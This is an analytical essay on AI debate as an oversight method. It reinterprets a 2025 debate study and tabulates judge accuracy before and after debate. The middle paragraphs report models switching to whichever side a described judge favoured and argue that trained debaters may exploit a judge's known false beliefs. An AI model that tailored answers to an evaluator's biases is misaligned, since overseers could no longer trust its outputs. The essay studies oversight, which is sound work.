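Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that models won more debates on contested questions when they defended the view they already held, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite view more highly.

The researchers take the first result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions. The sides the debaters believed in would then win more often however good the arguments were, which would also explain how the winning side could have the lower-rated arguments. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it, and it agreed with itself in 84.5% of judgments when the debaters spoke simultaneously.

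The study has a clearer result about debaters who choose their own side. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but switched much less when they had no description of the judge. In the actual debates, the researchers told the judge to be objective, so the study doesn't show whether switching would have helped the models win.

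In training, each debater chooses an answer and earns a reward if the judge accepts it. If the judge has a known bias, a debater may do best by choosing the answer that fits it. If both debaters do so, neither has a reason to correct the judge. A judge's false belief is then more harmful than ignorance, because the debaters know which false answer the judge favors.

### Sorting the results by condition

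The table compares judges who received different kinds of help. The starting figures for the hidden stories come from judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge and task | What the debaters could show | Before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories | Verified quotations | 48% | 76% |
| People, hidden stories | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | Citations to sources | 63% | 70% |
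| People, unfamiliar science | Arguments only | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science | Arguments only | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science | Arguments only | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, unfamiliar science | Arguments only | 72% | 48% |

The biggest gains came when debaters could fill an information gap with evidence that the judge could trust. Starting accuracy can't explain this, because people began at about 60% on both the stories and the COVID-19 claims but gained 28 points on the stories and seven on the claims. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different debaters and questions.

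Starting accuracy matters more when the debaters have only arguments to offer. Changing answers could reduce accuracy much more for models that began at 85% or above than for people who began near 50%. The models' accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

An ability gap doesn't rule out large gains. Critics improved some judges' labels by 14 points or more on code and logic problems that the judges could see in full, where the critic could point to something specific and the judge could test it. But being able to check a claim protects a judge only if the judge does so. The judges in two other pairs could have tested the critic's objections on the same kind of programming problem, but they gained nothing because they repeated the objections without testing them. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge accepted invented quotations from a solution that it could see.
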